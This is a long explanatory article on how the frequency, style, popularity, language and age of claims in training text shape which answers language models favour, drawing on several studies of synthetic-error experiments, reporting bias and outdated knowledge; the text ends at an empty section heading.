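The main corpus has 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution multiplies out the bracket to get 6x + 15, then subtracts 4x to get 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors, such as ending with 2x + 11. In another, the errors are coherent, meaning that every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule. For brackets the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, so 3(2x + 5) always becomes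 6x + 5.

In a second corpus, right and wrong solutions were equally common overall, but Krestnikov didn't pair them problem by problem. The main experiments used models with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters, mostly with four training runs for each size and kind of error. BLOOM has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these models.

Comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution can make a model seem to strongly favor the truth when it has only reproduced the frequencies in its training text. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are right and that the other half contain one of ten equally common errors. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. When compared with any single error, the correct solution is always more probable, with 50 / (50 + 5) = 91% of the probability the two share.

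Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with every error that the program writing the corpus could have produced:

share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + sum of p(each possible error)]

The model in the example scores 50%, the neutral value. A higher score means the model favours correct solutions more than their frequency warrants.

The result depends heavily on the measure. In the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors, the correct solution had 59.0% of the probability when compared with all possible errors, but 77.6% when compared with only the one error that the corpus contained for that problem. It won 87.4% of pairwise comparisons.

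The share can also be misleadingly low, because a model that can't do the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong solutions, even if it has never seen one. Krestnikov trained some models on similar problems with only correct solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% with 86 million parameters but only 64.1% with 3.5 million. A share below 50% may therefore show that the model is bad at mathematics, not that it prefers false solutions.

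### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The table gives the share for random errors in both corpora and for coherent errors in the second.

| Parameters | Random errors, main corpus | Random errors, second corpus | Coherent errors, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

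In the main corpus, only the largest models favoured correct solutions over random errors, but in the second corpus all except the smallest did. The advantage is modest. A model that matched the frequencies in its training text would show the same advantage if 59% of the solutions there were correct.

The correct solution had no advantage over coherent errors at any size. Its share in the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter text tends to have a higher probability. When the two solutions were equally long, the share was closer to 50%, between 46.7% and 49.3%.

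Frequency outweighed truth when the errors were coherent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they did so in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one possible error. A model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would have favoured the false solution in every pair, so the remaining 28% and 10% may reflect imperfect learning rather than a preference for truth.

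Correct solutions kept their advantage over random errors even when most solutions in the training text were wrong. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on text with two or four random errors for every correct solution. With two errors, the correct solution's share was 44.9%, compared with the 33.3% expected from frequency alone. With four, it was 36.1%, compared with 20%. Each result comes from only two training runs.

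The difference between the two kinds of error is larger when a model has to write out a solution, choosing the most likely token at each step. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on coherent ones. Both kinds of model failed completely at multi-step arithmetic, but averaged about 70% and 47% on the other three types of problem. A correct solution with half of the probability can easily be the most likely one when the other half is split among different errors, as in the argument that a question has one true answer and many false ones. Krestnikov therefore doesn't treat the gap as evidence that the models prefer the truth.

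### When the model can predict the error

One difference between random and coherent errors is that a model can't predict which random error it will see. Krestnikov varied how predictable the errors were in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. In multiplication problems, for example, the false answer was the true product plus one of ten fixed numbers. In the easiest version, the last digit of one of the numbers being multiplied determined which of the ten to add. A model could learn this rule and predict the false answer to a problem it had never seen. Other versions used the sum of two or three digits, and these rules were harder for the models to learn.

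| How the text chose the false answer | Share of the correct answer, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From the sum of all the numbers in the problem | 54.8% |
| From three digits | 48.8% |
| From two digits | 49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.4% |
| No false answers in the text | 97.2% |

The models never learned the version based on the sum of all the numbers, so its errors were as unpredictable to them as random ones. The share fell from about 5 points above neutral with random errors to about 7 points below neutral with the one-digit version. The larger models showed a similar fall.

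This doesn't show that the models came to prefer the predictable false answer. The correct answer still had 65.1% of the two answers' combined probability. A rough calculation from these averages gives about 43% to the correct answer, 23% to the false answer that the digit pointed to, and 33% to other false answers. A model that had fully learned the pattern would give the first two 50% each. The models may therefore have been less sure of the arithmetic rather than drawn towards the false system. Krestnikov acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities and the models no longer exist.

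Predictability also may not explain the whole change. In the three-digit version, the models had learned almost nothing about which error to expect. The correct answer had 91.6% of the probability when compared with only the expected error, about the same as in the earlier example with ten equally likely errors. Yet its share against all possible errors was 48.8%, not 55%. Krestnikov notes that the variety of errors differed between these conditions. This version used only ten different offsets, whereas the random errors came from about 17 possibilities per problem. Perhaps the correct answer gains an advantage only when the errors are varied enough as well as unpredictable.

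### Claims that did not survive

Krestnikov originally proposed that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. One rule can generate all the correct solutions, while a model would have to memorise random errors one by one. A single false rule is about as short as the true one, so on this account a model should favour neither. The longer the description a false system needs, the more the model should favour truth.

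Two experiments seemed to confirm this. In the first, each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, the proportion of pairs in which the smallest models favoured the correct solution rose from 79% to 90%. But the correct solution's share against all possible errors fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The extra rules spread the probability of error over more wrong solutions, so the models were less likely to favour any one of them over the correct solution.

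In the second experiment, a false rule required storing 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. For the model with 86 million parameters, the share of the correct solution against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov now treats both experiments as evidence against the original claim and describes compression as only a possible interpretation.

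In the second experiment, the rule that stored one number was an exception to the main result. It was false but consistent, with one possible error per problem, so the correct solution should have had no advantage. The correct solution's share was still above 50% at every size, from 55.6% in the largest models to about 63% in the two smallest. Krestnikov has no explanation for why this rule's results differed from the others. The experiments show that models can learn some consistent falsehoods as readily as the truth, but not that this holds for every consistent falsehood.

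A false rule might also be harder to learn when it has to fit with many true facts. In another experiment, Krestnikov tied a coherent error to other areas of mathematics by adding checks to the problems. The smallest models then favoured the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. This result is consistent with the idea, but Krestnikov measured only pairs, not the share.

### From arithmetic to ordinary text

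Krestnikov also tried the comparison on Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names, dates and numbers with others of the same type. In the coherent version, each item always had the same replacement, so every mention of France might become Brazil. The models favoured the true paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth either.

With random replacements, the models favoured the true paragraph in about 70% of pairs. This is no evidence of a preference for truth, because the typical paragraph contained eight replaced items, each with many possible substitutes, and a model that only matched frequencies would favour the true paragraph in nearly every pair. Krestnikov also tried to calculate the true item's share of the probability in paragraphs with a single replacement, using about 2,800 alternatives for each. Even an 86-million-parameter model trained on unaltered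 Wikipedia gave the true item only 5.6%, so the measure was useless for these paragraphs. The experiments don't show whether models resist scattered errors in ordinary text.

Even the 59% for mathematics is somewhat doubtful, because it comes from problems that were in the training text. When Krestnikov tested models on new problems, after less training, the share at 86 million parameters was 45.5%. It was clearly above 50% only at 418 million parameters and above, where Krestnikov had also switched to a newer model design. A model of the older design with 413 million parameters reached 51.2%. The models also learned from almost nothing but simple mathematics, so they had no wider knowledge to help them spot errors. Production models have such knowledge and may behave differently.

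### The apparent type of author

Unlike most real text, the texts in Krestnikov's main experiments contain no clue to which kind of solution comes next. A health agency and a conspiracy website write differently, and a model that can tell them apart can better predict what each will claim. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models group truthful sources by their shared features into a "truthful persona". A model could then give a true answer that is rare in its training text if the prompt suggests that a truthful source is writing.

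They tested this with Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After further training on true answers to some of the questions, the model answered 74% of the others truthfully, up from 39%, according to an automated judge. After training on false answers, it answered 10% truthfully. The questions were about unrelated facts, so the model could hardly have learned the new answers from the training examples. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't make it more truthful.

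The model may have improved simply by learning to reject a question's premise. As Joshi and colleagues point out, many of the questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, which is better evidence that training had a general effect.

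In an experiment with artificial data, researchers trained small models on arithmetic equations. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, and each equation began with a label for its author. In the first version, two authors nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the second, each author was truthful about different operators, so there was no generally truthful group. In the first version, the more truthful a new author had been about other operators, the more probability the models gave to true answers from that author. The results were much less consistent in the second version.

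A model can also infer the type of author from earlier statements, so the label isn't essential. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied a very simple model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. The model learned to represent the difference between true and false statements because this helped it predict later tokens.

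A small example shows why. Suppose half of all writers are right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so true and false answers are equally common overall. A model that ignores the context gives the true answer 50% and has an average penalty of 0.69. If a writer has just given one true answer, there is a 90% chance that they are one of the reliable ones, so the chance that their next answer is true is

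0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

After two true answers, the chance that the next is true rises to 89%, but after one false answer it falls to 18%. A model that uses this pattern reduces its average penalty to about 0.47. Training therefore rewards the model for giving true answers after true ones and false answers after false ones. It gives the model a way to tell the two groups apart but no reason to prefer the truthful one.

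### Formal style and agreement with the majority

Style can affect which claim a model learns, even when the later question gives no hint of who is writing. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each. A newspaper-style text might give one date of birth and a novel-style text another, with five texts for each version. They trained the already pretrained LLaMA2-7B on these biographies, then checked which version it assigned the higher probability. The pairwise test is fair here too, since each style gives only one answer.

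| Comparison | How often the model favoured the first version |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |

The preference for newspapers over novels was about as strong (64.8%) when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model was not just recalling the text that most resembled the question. Three other models also favoured newspapers over social media, by margins of 57% to 77%, and in one family of models the preference grew with model size.

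Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour the kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of the corpus. They tested this by attributing conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, further texts supported the first group's version more often than the second's, by as much as nine to one. For others, the two versions were equally frequent, with one biography from each group and no further texts. The model came to favour the first group's version of these people too, even when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

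The same method could remove or reverse the preference for formal style. The model favoured neither newspapers nor novels when other texts supported both equally, but it favoured novels when those texts supported the novels nine times out of ten. This is good evidence that agreement with the majority can create such a preference, though Li and colleagues used invented facts and did not test how the original preference arose during pretraining.

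Frequency can therefore influence a model's confidence in a claim indirectly. A model may favour a claim that appears only once because its source, or similar sources, agreed with most of the text on other matters. This helps if the majority is usually right. If the majority repeats an error, the same process should lead the model to favour sources that repeat it and discount those that correct it.

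## Where the amount of text matches the facts and where it is skewed

The most common claim in a model's training text is a better guide to the truth on some subjects than on others. It should be true when errors are scattered and easy to catch, but it is less reliable on subjects where people mostly write about what is unusual, or hardly write at all.

### When the most common claim should be true

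A claim gets into a corpus because someone believes it and writes it down, and other people may then copy it. For each possible answer to a question, let b be the share of people who believe it, w the chance that someone who believes it writes it down, and c the average number of texts that result, including copies. The expected number of texts giving that answer is proportional to b × w × c. The true answer should therefore be the most common if, for every false answer,

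(b_true / b_false) × (w_true / w_false) × (c_true / c_false) > 1

Suppose 80% of people know the true answer and 10% believe a particular false one, so the first ratio is 8. The false answer makes a better story, so the people who believe it are four times as likely to write about it, and each of them leads to three times as many texts. The product is then 8 × 1/4 × 1/3, or about 0.67, so the false answer is more common in the corpus even though only a tenth of people believe it.

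The formula applies only to questions with one settled answer, since otherwise there is no true answer to count. The first ratio is higher when the answer is easy to check and being wrong has consequences. A traveller who is wrong about a train time misses the train, whereas someone who is wrong about the cause of a medieval war can repeat the mistake for life. The other two ratios stay close to 1 if people don't choose what to write or copy by how new or interesting it is. The formula gives only expected numbers, so it also requires many independent writers. With three texts, or three hundred copies of one text, chance may determine which answer appears most often.

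The table applies these conditions to eight kinds of claim. Most of it is inference, because researchers have rarely counted the true and false versions of a claim in a corpus.

| Kind of claim | Is the most common claim likely to be true? | Why | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals and physical constants | Usually | One settled answer that is easy to look up | Inference; measurements show only that models' answers about capitals vary little between languages |
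| Arithmetic | Yes, if the sum appears in text at all | Anyone can check it, and errors scatter | Inference |
| Dated events | Usually, for well-known events | Records fix the date, but writers copy one another | Inference |
| Obscure biographies | Uncertain | Few writers, who may share one source | Inference about the text; measurements show that models do badly on rare subjects |
| Typical properties of everyday things | Often not, going by which words occur together | People leave out the obvious | Measurement, for colours |
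| Risks and causes of death | Often not, going by the number of mentions | Coverage favours the dramatic | Measurement, for crashes and for newspaper reports of deaths |
| Local facts outside rich countries | Uncertain | Few writers, and some of them far away | Inference about the text; measurements show that models do worse in some regions |
| Contested judgments | The question has no settled answer | The majority may differ between communities | Inference |

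### Leaving out the obvious

Reporting bias is the tendency to write about the unusual and omit the obvious. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

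Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the skew. One is Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should be as informative as necessary but no more, so people rarely mention that a man has two legs. The other is that people write about what interests them or matters to them. A report on a forest fire will mention destroyed houses but probably not dead chipmunks.

Every report of a murder could be accurate, and the corpus would still make murder look more common than breathing. The argument from scattered errors doesn't apply here, because it concerns texts that answer the same question. Hardly any writers discuss whether people breathe more often than they murder, so a reader who uses word counts to answer that question is mistaking mentions for judgments about frequency.

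The same counts can be a good guide to one question but not to another. Gordon and Van Durme compared web mentions of crashes with American figures for 2006.

| | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycles | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Aeroplanes | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

Someone who judged the number of crashes by the number of mentions would correctly put cars first but would wrongly put planes ahead of motorcycles, getting two of the three comparisons right. If they used the same counts to judge the danger per mile, they would get only one right, because motorcycles are the most dangerous of the three and have the fewest mentions. The comparison is rough, since the web text covers many years and countries, and one plane crash can kill hundreds of people. Those death tolls are also why people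 write about plane crashes, so the number of mentions partly reflects how severe a crash can be, though not the risk of one.

Gordon and Van Durme also used KNEXT, a program that extracts general claims from text. It found almost a million statements that a person may have eyes and fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen. This would mislead only someone who compared those two counts. It is better to compare how often a claim is made with how often it is denied, and presumably very few texts say that people have no spleen. When KNEXT's output included two rival claims, the more common one could be right. For example, it found 327 statements that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 that the Sun may revolve around the Earth.

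However, higher counts didn't reliably mean better claims. In an earlier evaluation of 480 of KNEXT's claims, people rated claims it had found more than once as more acceptable than claims it had found only once, but further repetitions made little difference. In the earlier example with 11 possible answers, each additional independent text added evidence. That may not be true of general claims, because their counts depend mostly on how interesting the subject is.

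### Whether models inherit the omission

A language model might reproduce reporting bias or correct for it. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) uses American statistics to estimate how often people do or experience various things, from blinking to being murdered. It compares these estimates with web counts and with the probabilities that three models gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___". It measures the differences from the estimates with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the second part of the cross-entropy formula given earlier.

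The divergence from real frequencies was 2.94 for the web counts, 3.08 for the model RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models were more accurate than the counts for some common actions, such as eating, but they overestimated rare events, in some cases by more than the text did. BERT overestimated the frequency of dying, perhaps because it was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

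This is weak evidence of what the models had learned about the world. As Shwartz and Choi point out, a model's scores don't represent frequencies. A sentence that begins "The person is" may well continue with something newsworthy, so a model that predicts text accurately should predict that.

Colours make a cleaner test, because researchers can ask directly what colour most bananas are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (*The World of an Octopus*, 2021) found "green banana" 332% more often than "yellow banana" in a large collection of books, or about 4.3 times as often. If nine in ten bananas that people come across are yellow (an invented figure), writers would have to be about 39 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as of a yellow one to produce that ratio.

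In one study, people judged how often 521 everyday objects appear in each of 11 colours. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, the colour mentioned most often with the object in books matched people's judgment 43.9% of the time. This is much better than the 9% expected from guessing, so word counts carry some information about colour, but the most frequently mentioned colour was still wrong for more than half of these objects. In Wikipedia, it matched for only 25.3%.

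Paik and colleagues then tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The models' predictions had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the word counts but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgments. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits models that learn only from text, and argued that it does the most harm for objects with a single typical colour. The evidence for the second claim is thin, since the correlation with people's judgments was 0.40 for those objects and 0.43 for objects that can be any colour.

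Results from larger models soon cast doubt on the first claim. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to models with up to 540 billion parameters. When the prompt included five worked examples, accuracy on objects with one typical colour rose from 20% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 82% for the largest. The largest PaLM model, from Google, scored 81%. Across all objects, the predictions of these two largest models correlated more closely with people's judgments than with the word counts.

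The largest PaLM model did much worse without the worked examples, scoring 53%. The examples may have made it clearer that the question was about typical colours and not about which word usually comes before "banana".

It is less clear how a model could learn obvious facts from text that omits them. Gordon and Van Durme had suggested that some sentences give indirect evidence. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Such sentences are useless to a program that counts pairs of neighbouring words, but a large model might learn from them. Liu and colleagues raise the simpler possibility that longer passages do state the typical colour and that large models retain these passages better. They couldn't check this because their counts covered only phrases of two or three words.

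So for the colours of common objects, a model can do much better than the word counts it learned from. This may not be true of everything people leave unsaid. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that reporting bias is one reason models are worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones than at telling possible events from impossible ones. Text overrepresents unlikely events but almost never mentions impossible ones. For models that learn from images and captions, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that more scale doesn't solve the problem, and examines whether people describing images must be told explicitly to mention what they would otherwise leave out.

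### Famous wrong answers

People also write far more about some people and places than about others. A name can therefore be familiar to a model whether or not it is the right answer to a given question. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether models choose famous wrong answers over obscure right ones.

Abdallah and colleagues used 12,210 questions from four existing collections. For each question, they had GPT-4o generate 20 wrong answers, some well known and some obscure. They measured each answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024 and combined the correct answer with different sets of three wrong ones. They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

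Page views were a reasonable measure of how familiar the names were to the models. The correlation between a name's page views and the probability a model gave it when no question was asked averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.51 to 0.85. The correct answers tended to be obscure. Their median popularity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.09 and 0.17, depending on the collection.

But this doesn't mean popularity is a bad cue for ordinary questions. Abdallah and colleagues asked GPT-4o to include well-known wrong answers, and dropped any question for which they couldn't find three wrong answers more popular than the correct one. This removed the questions with the most famous correct answers, where choosing the most popular answer would have worked.

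If models are drawn to popular names, they should do worst when all the wrong options are more popular than the correct one and best when they are all less popular. The averages over all 22 models don't show this.

| Wrong options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% |
| The three most popular, all more popular than the correct answer | 43.8% |
| Three in descending order of popularity, all more popular than the correct answer | 42.4% |
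| One very popular and two moderately popular | 40.1% |
| All less popular than the correct answer | 43.3% |

Abdallah and colleagues base their case mainly on a different figure, the correlation between a chosen option's popularity and whether it was correct. This was −0.29 when the wrong options were random and −0.88 when they were the three most popular ones. But when every wrong option is more popular than the right one, a model that guessed at random would also show a strong negative correlation. On questions the models could answer without options, 99.8% of the errors went to a more popular name, but this means little for the same reason. They also report that models choose popular wrong answers 66% of the time. That figure comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite on one collection, where the model was wrong 69% of the time whether the wrong options were popular or random.

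The equal averages don't prove there is no bias, because another effect could cancel it out. As Abdallah and colleagues note, a very famous name may have little to do with the question, which makes it easier to rule out. They tried to exclude differences in plausibility by having GPT-4o rate how reasonable each wrong answer seemed, and the ratings correlated only weakly with popularity (0.19 to 0.23). This doesn't show how easy the three most popular options were to rule out. The comparison with less popular options is also diluted, because questions without enough of them kept their random options.

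Better evidence comes from larger commercial models, which Abdallah and colleagues tested on 874 of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with random wrong options, 58.7% with the most popular ones and 67.3% with less popular ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6% in the same conditions. Accuracy for o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, fell from 70.1% with random options to 64.5% with the most popular ones. These drops of 6 to 7 points are what a preference for famous names would produce. It is unclear why they appear in these models but not in the smaller models' average.

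Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction that lowers the probability of popular options. It raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8% when all the wrong options were more popular than the right one, but always choosing the least popular option would score 100% there. When the wrong options were random, the gain was 7 points. Even this gain may depend on having excluded questions with famous answers, and penalizing popularity could reduce accuracy where the famous answer is usually right.

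### The same question in another language

When a model learns from several languages, the most common version of a fact may differ between them. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (2025) found that Wikipedia's language editions contradict one another. Some tables have wrong values, some are out of date, and some leave out information that other editions include. A model that followed each edition perfectly would therefore give different answers in different languages.

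*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested four models on the same facts in different languages, sampling 20 answers to each question. It measured how much the answers differed between two languages with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the distributions of answers are identical. The average distance was lowest between Spanish and Swedish (0.13) and highest between Bulgarian and Korean (0.28). It also varied by the kind of fact, from 0.13 for capitals to 0.40 for people's cities of origin and 0.41 for their occupations.

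This fits the condition that a question should have one settled answer. A country normally has one capital, but a person can be both a physicist and a philosopher, so models that name a different occupation in each language may be right both times. The distance measures only disagreement, so it could also miss a mistake that models agree on.

*SWORD* (2026) tested how accurately models judged 20,000 statements based on Wikidata as true or false, with 2,500 statements in each of eight languages. Two of the models almost never expressed uncertainty, so their accuracy was lower in some languages entirely because they gave more wrong answers. A user who asked in one of those languages would have had no warning that the answers were less reliable.

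*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that larger models answered trivia questions more accurately, but the accuracy of several models with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages. Models trained specifically for French, German or Italian often did at least as well in that language as in English. This suggests that accuracy depends on the amount of training text in a language, not just on the language itself.

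Some differences between languages don't need correcting. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that compares answers about maternal and infant health in two languages and separates factual conflicts from cultural ones. The answer to "What is jaundice?" should be the same everywhere, but the answer to "Who assists in childbirth?" depends on the country. A model that answered the second question with the most common answer across all its text would describe the places that produce the most text.

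### Places with little text

Models also tend to know less about poorer regions. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could reconstruct travel routes. The models did consistently worse in Africa, the Middle East, Oceania, South America and South Asia than in Europe, North America and Southeast Asia, with gaps of up to 50% between Africa and North America. GPT-4.1 did unusually well in South Asia, mostly on hiking trails in Bhutan.

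In *ListQA* (2026), where models had to list facts from Wikipedia, they did worst on Africa and Asia but at least as well on South America as on Europe, so the pattern isn't simply one of rich and poor countries. However, 78% of the questions were about North America, so the samples for other continents were small. Both papers attribute the gaps to a lack of training text about the lower-scoring regions. That is plausible, but the regional scores alone can't confirm it, because the questions might also differ in difficulty.

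*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) describes how a model that has seen little about a country might invent a precise figure, give a vague description, or refuse to answer. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026), Llama-3 8B mostly refused. Only 11.4% of its answers to questions about countries' AI sectors and policies contained factual claims, and refusals were more common for sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, South Asia and the Pacific islands. The audit didn't check whether those claims were correct. If many were invented, refusing would have been better.

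### A false majority or too little text

A model can give a wrong answer because most of the relevant text is wrong or because there is hardly any relevant text. More text of the same kind helps when there is too little, but makes the problem worse when most of it is wrong. Suppose each question has one true and one false answer, and each independent writer is right 60% of the time on one subject and 40% on another. The table shows how often the majority is right.

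| Independent texts | Writers right 60% of the time | Writers right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

On the first subject, a developer can collect more text, for example from local newspapers or in the local language. A model can also search for the answer. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) cites earlier research in which search made Gemini slightly more accurate. It also reports that language models draw on less local and less diverse news than search engines do, so a model's search may return some of the same skew. If a search finds nothing, the model's answer should be "I don't know."

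On the second subject, the model needs evidence from people who have checked the facts, or from a different kind of source. A table of crashes per mile corrects the impression left by thousands of news stories, but it barely changes a count of texts. With reporting bias, the texts may all be accurate, so asking the right question can be enough, as it was in the worked examples on colours.

Sampling several answers to the same question can help distinguish the two problems. When a model has seen little about a subject, its answers will often vary, as in the earlier example of birthdays. When most of the text it learned from on a subject gives the same wrong answer, it will mostly repeat that answer, just as it would a correct one. But a model that has seen little about a subject may also give a default answer, such as the largest city when asked for a capital, and then its answers will agree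 too.

Asking a model the same question in another language is a further check. If the question has only one right answer and the model answers differently in Spanish and Korean, at least one answer is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because the texts in one language may be translations of those in the other.

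## When the most common claim is out of date

A claim can be false without anyone having made a mistake. When someone new takes office, the texts that named the previous holder stay in the corpus, though they were correct when written. A person or model that judges by frequency will count them together with the new ones.

Suppose someone holds an office for ten years and 1,000 texts a year name them as its holder, for a total of 10,000. If 1,500 texts a year then name the successor, only 13% of all the texts name the current holder after one year, and 31% do after three. The successor needs almost seven years (10,000 / 1,500) to match the predecessor's total, so one who serves only five years never does.

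The time a new claim takes to become more common than the outdated one is proportional to how long the old claim was true. A claim that has held for decades is usually safe to believe, but once it becomes false, it stays the most common one for longest. Outdated texts all give the same answer, so we can't count on errors being scattered among many different answers. Independent checking doesn't solve the problem either, since 10,000 authors could each have checked the fact and been right when they wrote.

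### Dates and tenses

Dates can solve the problem if the model uses them. Suppose one text in five states the year it was written. A year after the change, 300 texts dated to the new year name the successor as the current holder, and none name the predecessor. If the prompt gives that year, the most common answer among texts with the same date is already the right one. If the prompt gives no year, the model has to answer from texts of all dates.

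Tense helps less in identifying who holds the office now. Writers start using "was" for the predecessor, so the number of present-tense claims about that person stops growing. But the 10,000 older texts still use "is", because hardly anyone edits them.

A model may also answer different questions as if they were asked in different years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* includes questions that can reveal this, such as those about Merriam-Webster's latest word of the year, the host of the latest football World Cup and the US vice-president. At the end of 2023, the answers were "authentic", Qatar and Harris. A model that relies on frequency would probably not answer every question for the same year, because a vice-president is usually described as current in at least four years of text and a word of the year in only one.

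### Why a corpus is older than its cutoff

Developers often state a cutoff, the date at which they stopped collecting training text, but most of that text can be much older. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) therefore measured what they call the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that a model fits best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and found which month's versions each model gave the highest probability.

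The training text of the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models best fitted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in that text were versions from before 2023. Most of these old versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawl made in 2023 includes copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years before, and repeated crawls can collect the same old copy many times. The software for removing duplicates missed some copies that differed only in spacing or a few edited words.

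The developers of another model, FalconRW, trained it on web crawls that ran to February 2023 and left out Wikipedia's own site. The model still fitted Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020 best, because other sites had copied the articles.

Models trained on a collection called the Pile were an exception. They best fitted Wikipedia from March 2020, the date of the copy that the Pile's developers had included three times. Models trained on a version of the Pile without the duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff. Repeating an encyclopedia can thus make a model more up to date as well as more accurate.

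The effective cutoff matched the stated one for *New York Times* articles, which don't change from month to month as Wikipedia pages do. The gap seems to arise mainly where people revise a page and copies of the old versions remain elsewhere. These models are now old, and developers may have become better at removing such copies. Most sentences in an old version of a page are still true, so an early effective cutoff doesn't show how many of a model's answers are out of date.

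Some tests identify only the newest events a model has learned about. *LLMLagBench* (2025), for example, uses questions about events with known dates, and reports that Grok-4 answered well up to late 2024 and then increasingly declined to answer. But a model that has learned about an event from late 2024 can still give an answer that was correct in 2019 and has changed several times since.

### Which year a model answers from

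In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia tables to create 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and compared models' answers with the correct ones for each year. Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019.

They then tried to make the model answer as of a later year, which they call temporal alignment. One method added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five examples. Another trained the model further on 2022 answers to about 5,000 questions, without mentioning a year. The second method worked better and raised the score for 2022 on other questions by up to 62% relative to the original model.

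The further training used questions that Llama 2 could already answer correctly at least some of the time, and the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages. The model had therefore probably learned the newer answers during pretraining but gave them a lower probability than the older ones. This is good evidence that more common old answers can keep a model from giving newer ones it has also learned. This doesn't explain everything, since the model still did better on 2021 than on 2022. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training text contained less about the most recent year.

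### Outdated answers in recent models

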